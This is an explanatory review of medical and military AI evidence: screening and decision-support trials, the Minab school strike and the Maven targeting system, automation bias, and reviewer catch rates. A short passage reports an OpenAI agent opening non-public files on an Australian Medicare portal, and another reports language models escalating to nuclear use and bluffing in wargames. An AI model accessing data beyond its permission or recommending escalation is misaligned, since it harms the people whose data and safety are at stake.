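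A model's score on its own can differ greatly from the score of doctors who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, described a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92. Its high score did not carry over to the doctors who used it, and presumably a low score would not carry over in full either.

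Note-writing tools can insert something nobody said or omit something that mattered. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. If inventions occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. Newer models may do better. The study did not measure how many of these errors doctors miss when they check notes before signing.

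There is also some evidence of benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) cited a pilot trial in Japan in which a language model drafted notes and a clinician checked them. These notes were better than those clinicians wrote unaided, and no less accurate. The result applies to the quality of records when a person approves the drafts.

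An error left in a note may spread further now that other models read the record. In a second Mount Sinai study, from February 2026, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries, such as cold milk for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that the nine models tested frequently repeated the false advice across more than a million prompts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the models tend to treat confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study does not show how common such errors are. But if one tool invents a dose and another summarises the chart, the second tool is unlikely to catch the error reliably.

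### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the image. It alone determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but it only advised them on whether there was a cancer.

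Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The false positive rate was about 1.5 per cent in both groups.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the latest results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They compared rates of interval cancer, which are more closely tied to patient health than the earlier measures. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often aggressive. The AI group had 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the other group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

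ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented this as a 12 per cent reduction. The trial can't support that claim, because the difference could easily be chance: the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did so, though narrowly. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also described the reduction as non-significant. For a method that does away with nearly half the readings, being no worse is still a valuable result.

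Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the software had only caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the two differences should be much closer. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case treatment only harmed her. Both kinds count towards the trial's gain in sensitivity, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent.

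The expert panel thought the extra cancers suggested a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but inconclusive, since small tumours are also the most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should help clarify this, because if AI did find cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

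AI reduces radiologists' workload, but by less than 44 per cent of their week. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, puts the reading time for one screening mammogram at 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, MASAI's saving of roughly 47,000 readings comes to about 400 to 800 hours over the 20 months of recruitment. By the Norwegian study's calculation, even halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total work, because they also examine women with symptoms.

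Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy has produced similar gains in detection. Sánchez described a trial of 685 patients in which the share with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The doctor still decided what to remove. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

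### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a decision-support tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at each stage of the visit. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for a possible danger. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can disregard the advice.

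*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The reviewers saw only the written record, and the tool prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group said they did not feel better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

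A later randomised trial had a larger research team from outside the company and used patient health as its main outcome. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The raw figures had shown a higher failure rate with the tool. Adjustment can reverse a result in this way when patients are unevenly split between the groups, and one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The adjusted result was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000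 patients to one more.

As in the earlier study, the records improved. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI. Several factors may explain why patients' health did not clearly improve as well. About 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians, so its care may have been better than average. Officers also often disregarded the AI's advice. They followed it fully in only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts considered about 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe. The experts judged 4 per cent to be unsafe to some degree.

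An average can hide a rare but large benefit. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to notice the sound of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. A few such cases, or a few serious injuries, would hardly change the overall failure rate among 9,000 patients. The researchers found no harm attributable to the tool, but estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions.

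The tool may be worth having even if the health benefit is small. It cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Trials of systems acting alone

There are few trials of medical AI that acts without a clinician's approval, and the main ones measured accuracy or workload rather than health. Sánchez summarised a trial of the first autonomous retinal screening system in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2 per cent of those with diabetic eye disease, so about one patient in eight with the disease would get a false all-clear. It correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without the disease. Whether the system saves sight depends on how many patients would otherwise have had no screening, which an accuracy trial doesn't measure.

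*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on a Spanish breast-screening trial in which the mammograms of 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In the standard process, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software classified the low-risk mammograms as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

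The second process cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased the number of women called back for further tests by 14.8 per cent, more than the researchers had set as acceptable. Radiologists read every mammogram in the parallel process, so no woman had to rely on the software's all-clear. This made the trial safe to run, but the trial therefore did not show what happens to women when the software's decision is final.

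The MASAI results don't fill this gap. Jessie Gommers, first author of the latest paper, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read each mammogram. The law may also discourage such trials. The Norwegian researchers understood the European Union's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, although they thought its definition of oversight might eventually allow software to read low-risk mammograms alone.

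## Military and security AI: the Minab strike and other failures

Outsiders who study failures of military AI cannot inspect target lists, so they usually infer what went wrong from the damage. The best-documented case is a US strike that destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan the campaign, and people who have studied the strike disagree about how much the software contributed.

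### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base form one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

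Besides the satellite images, there was evidence online. Reuters found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and appeared in a local business listing, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

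The US military's main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the database. Staff also reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database as built in the 1980s and still heavily dependent on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

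Each location in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A source told The Washington Post that responsibility for Minab's entry probably lay with either the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, or the Defense Intelligence Agency (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). The source thought the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

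According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times found that the officials who chose targets had relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the other reported details, because the school's wall, entrance and football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed these changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer pictures would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

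### From the order to the missiles

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of what happened next, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials who spoke anonymously. In late February, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. Negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

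Much of the target list predated the order, because the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on the list. Planners added hundreds more locations in the final weeks. Three people familiar with the process said the older targets may not have been reviewed again.

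The site's entry went into Maven with its military label. Maven uses data from more than 150 sources, and in this campaign it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

People could still have stopped the strike. The platform that staff use to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts, and two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

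Commanders can also use target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and Centcom's team for it had shrunk from ten people to one.

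Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders took part in approving targets, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record. Five people who each miss one error in five would all miss the same error only about once in 3,000 if their mistakes were independent, but the fifth reviewer adds almost no protection if all five trust the same wrong entry.

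Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning. The school's staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10.45, but a teacher, a parent and an Iranian newspaper put the first missile between 11.15 and 11.30. The teacher said a second missile followed less than a minute later.

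A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection. Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, found that the second strike hit that room and that a third probably landed close by. Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Iran's education ministry counted three. The attack also hit at least five buildings across the wider compound.

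### How many people died

| Source | When | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, relayed by a resident to Associated Press | End of the first day | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media | Within days | 168 |
| Iranian state media, cited by The Washington Post | 11 March | At least 175 |
| US public radio, on Michigan Public | 12 March | At least 165 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156 |
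| Airwars | Latest assessment | 157 to 168 |

Early counts were unreliable because the explosions left about 40 per cent of the bodies unidentifiable at first. The prosecutor's lower figure came after DNA tests and includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

These two counts deserve the most weight because they are based largely on named victims, and because an Iranian official had little political reason to lower a number that the government was using against the United States. Iran's football team later wore "#168" pins at the World Cup. Some news reports give 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. The 168 in those reports may be a count of all the dead, not just the children, since the prosecutor described it as the earlier figure for the total.

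### What is on the record

Public evidence leaves little doubt that an American missile hit the school. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video showing a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told a House committee that his staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that "only one of them correlated with a US strike", the one at Minab. He did not accept responsibility, and he said the school was on an active IRGC base. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

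Cooper had also confirmed in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, and said humans would always make the final decision on what to hit. Anyone can check the school's visible features in commercial satellite images.

Accounts of why the Minab strike happened come almost entirely from anonymous officials. They are the source for the analyst's note, the bypassed alerts, the missing civilian-harm review and the claim that staff relied too much on Maven. They also disclosed the preliminary finding that the US military was responsible, which The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed to two officials familiar with the inquiry.

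The claim about the analyst's note is the best supported of these. An official described the note to the Associated Press, and the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg also reported it, although all three may have relied on some of the same sources. The claim about Maven has less support. An official who approved the target, or whose colleagues did, also has a reason to blame the software or the database.

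The full investigation could settle much of this, but in October officials were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have reviewed all the relevant intelligence, but Cohen reported that by early July nobody had asked it to. A US official told him the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

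The known facts also don't establish an error rate for the campaign. One mistaken target among the first 1,000 is a minimum, because US investigators could not visit most of the bombed sites. Another strike that day killed 22 people at a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, and a UN-backed mission attributed it to the United States, Hindustan Times reported.

### Four explanations

Bloomberg's sources said that Pentagon investigators found three contributing causes: faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff relied on Maven to detect when the intelligence behind a target was outdated or inconsistent, and nobody has explained why they expected it to. They apparently assumed that the software had already made a check that it did not make. This differs from the usual automation bias, in which people ignore evidence that contradicts the machine.

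Palantir, the company that makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data fed into the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence against its software. Even if the software worked as specified, people could have relied on it too heavily. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such checks were technically feasible, but not that Palantir had earlier agreed to provide them.

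In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike. He wrote that the compound was a fixed target that analysts would have selected in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, analysts missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

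That is a good argument for using AI to check target lists, but it doesn't show that AI played no part in this strike. A system that can find the school's website can protect people only if someone sets it to search. Albergotti was also writing in March, months before Bloomberg and CNN reported what officials had said about Maven and the alerts. He acknowledged that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and The Washington Post reported that it did both in this campaign.

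Law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blamed the way the Pentagon makes targeting decisions. She pointed to similar errors in earlier US strikes. In 2015 American forces hit a medical facility in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians in Kabul after misidentifying them. A study of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof accepted that AI can multiply such errors and concluded that this makes the design of the decision process more important.

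Her account fits the reported facts best, because it covers the unlinked note, the optional vetting and the bypassed alerts as well as the software. But almost any mistaken strike could count as a failure of process, so her account gives little guidance on what to fix first.

Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the target list if the database had listed it as a school. The old classification was therefore close to a necessary cause. Without Maven, the site might still have been on the list, but planners would have struggled to process 1,000 targets in a few days. They would have had to strike fewer places or start later, and a smaller campaign might never have reached the school. Maven probably did not create the error, but it helped the military act on many old entries before anyone had rechecked them.

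The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also suggest different remedies. If staff wrongly believed that Maven would flag old intelligence, better training or a new software check could help. If commanders saw such warnings and bypassed them, another warning would do little unless someone had the power to delay the strike. Both may be true of different people at different stages.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent. In 2024, Bloomberg had reported that soldiers of an American airborne corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with much worse results in snow.

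That is a serious weakness in a system for finding vehicles, but it doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the targets in Iran were wrong. It also doesn't explain Minab, where the main problem was an old label on a known building. A system with perfect image recognition could have made the same error if it took the label from the database and nobody used it to examine the picture.

### Two older failures

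The human role was different in a false alarm at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Satellites designed to detect the heat of missile launches signalled one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as missile exhaust.

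In later interviews, Petrov said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. His decision is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm.

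Petrov had information from outside the system that raised the alarm, and the reviewers of the Minab target apparently did not. Neither the radar data nor his expectations about a first strike came from the satellites. The people approving the Minab strike seem to have seen the same classification at every stage.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the Patriot air-defence system had even less time. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radar transmitters, and the battery received no reply to the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

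The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes, including classification criteria that were too broad and a probable failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

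A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties with up to 60 Patriot units in the field, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Iraqi missiles were rare by comparison. Even a very low misclassification rate could therefore be expected to produce some friendly-fire incidents, for the same reason that an accurate watchlist stops mostly innocent travellers.

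Neither system used modern machine learning, but both met signals their designers had not expected, much like a trained model under distribution shift.

### Language models in simulated crises

Another concern is that language models, if used to advise on a crisis, might recommend escalation. There is no public record of a state going to war on a model's advice, so researchers have studied this risk with games.

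In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model played eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

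All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the extra training developers use to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. The models could bluff because the signal did not have to match the action.

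At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 per cent, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a major concession, although the rules allowed both. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

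The deadline result is probably the most useful one for a defence ministry, because it means that a model that appears cautious in one test may behave differently when the time limit changes. This is a practical reason to test a model under the conditions in which staff would use it.

The percentages are weak evidence of how states would behave. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the rules can reward a player for holding out. The designer decides which actions are available and how the opponent's moves appear. Payne's simulation also included accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen. The sample was small, at 21 games among three models, and there was no matched group of human players to show how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

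A real government also has advisers, allies, generals and a public, any of whom may object. If it used a language model, it would most likely use it to support officials' decisions, and those officials might choose very differently from the model, just as doctors who used GPT-4 scored differently from GPT-4 alone. A more informative experiment would randomly assign experienced officials to play the same crisis with or without a model's advice, and compare their decisions.

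### Harm from AI that the operator never installed

In all the military failures above, an armed force operated the system. Public infrastructure is also exposed to AI that belongs to outsiders. In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The portal's operator had not installed the agent, so it could not have used the usual safeguards for a new medical or government system, such as testing the agent before use, training staff to question its output or switching it off. An organisation in that position can secure its own portal and watch for unusual access, but it depends on the AI company to stop the agent and promptly report which files it opened.

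## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Hospitals and armed forces often defend their AI systems by saying that a human makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper said this about the air campaign against Iran, and in the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot a physician had to authorise every refill. The safety this adds depends on how often the human notices that the system is wrong.

To notice an error, a reviewer needs information that did not come from the system, and enough time and skill to use it. Petrov had such information in 1983, but the people who approved the Minab target apparently did not. To act on it, a reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and no reason to fear a penalty for refusing. A nurse may have the right to question a dose, but she will probably do so less often if her manager reprimands her for every delay.

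### The catch rate

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. Reviewers can also do harm by overriding correct outputs.

| Reviewer | System's errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Careful | 90% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Deferential | 40% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Careful but distrustful | 90% | 3% | 3.1% |

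The deferential reviewer leaves six times as many errors as the careful one. The distrustful reviewer does worse than no reviewer, because 49 of every 50 outputs are correct to begin with. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, and a wrong override is as harmful as a missed error, review does more harm than good once the reviewer overrides more than about 1.8 per cent of correct outputs.

How often a reviewer agrees with a system is weak evidence of what share of its errors the reviewer catches. A doctor who approved everything would agree with this system every time and be right in 98 per cent of cases, but would catch none of its errors. The Utah physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, but that figure doesn't show how many bad renewals they would have let through.

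Catch rates are also hard to measure in ordinary work, because errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI support for pathologists in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. Pathologists benefited overall, and in 477 readings they correctly diagnosed a case they had got wrong without AI, but they had only 120 chances to catch a mistake by the AI. Researchers who want to study such mistakes therefore usually insert them deliberately.

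### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment that Sánchez reviewed, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would explain part of each gap.

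Two smaller studies compared the same readers' work with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable when working alone and 23.3 per cent with the AI. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

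The other study tested how well readers detect cancers that the software misses. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI missed, Sánchez reports, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with AI, which is almost exactly the catch rate of the deferential reviewer in the table. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers treat the absence of an AI mark as some evidence that an image is clear.

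Written advice can mislead as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

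Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases it concerned, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Having more than 12 minutes per case and access to their usual reference sources did not prevent this loss. All the physicians had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

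Some groups of reviewers defer to AI much more than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who were looking at the kind of image they see every day and relied mostly on their own judgement. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

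Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

All these experiments differ from a working ward in two ways, which may affect the results in opposite directions. No patient was at risk, so participants may have taken less care than usual. But in the two trials with planted advice, 30 to 50 per cent of the test cases contained an error, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers of a system that is nearly always right rarely see errors that would make them suspicious. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

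Better software can therefore reduce errors by less than its developers expect. If an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch only 40 per cent of errors instead of 70 per cent, the final error rate stays at 0.6 per cent.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known test in a national security setting. In it, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they saw advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

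People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so these rates also include people who used the system well by switching to a correct answer.

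In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, this time separating right advice from wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants, members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, while the comparison group did so in about 18 per cent.

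This is encouraging for armed forces, but military training may not be the reason. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the researchers adjusted for this. A student with a clear picture of a wing can also check the advice easily, but an analyst with a list of 1,000 targets cannot.

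### Loss of skill

Reviewers catch a system's errors using the same skill they would use to do the work without it. If that skill declines through lack of practice, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

The main evidence that reviewers lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. The study was not randomised, so the later patients may simply have had fewer growths to find.

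A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but their adjusted results without it were about the same before and after that period.

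The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with any detection rate from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. AI had also not improved these doctors' detection while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Training with AI may even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had learned with AI, but the study included only six doctors. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, though the evidence so far is mixed. A hospital can test for it cheaply by having staff do some cases without AI and tracking the results.

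### Too many alerts and too little trust

People also reject advice they should accept. One example is alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many that were false or unimportant. Epic's second sepsis model produced up to 35 alerts for each correct one, so a nurse who ignored them all could be right 34 times out of 35. After that experience, telling staff to pay more attention is unlikely to stop them from dismissing alerts.

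A less sensitive system can therefore protect more patients. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of sepsis cases but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only half its alerts. At best, staff act on 30 per cent of cases. If a higher threshold reduced the model's sensitivity to 45 per cent but staff acted on 90 per cent of its alerts, they would respond to about 40 per cent of cases.

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often disregarded the AI's advice, though experts considered most of it safe. Some of that advice may have been safe but unnecessary, so not every refusal was necessarily a mistake. The harm from rejecting correct output is clearer in an example from Kahn and colleagues. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under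 extreme stress, rejected the output.

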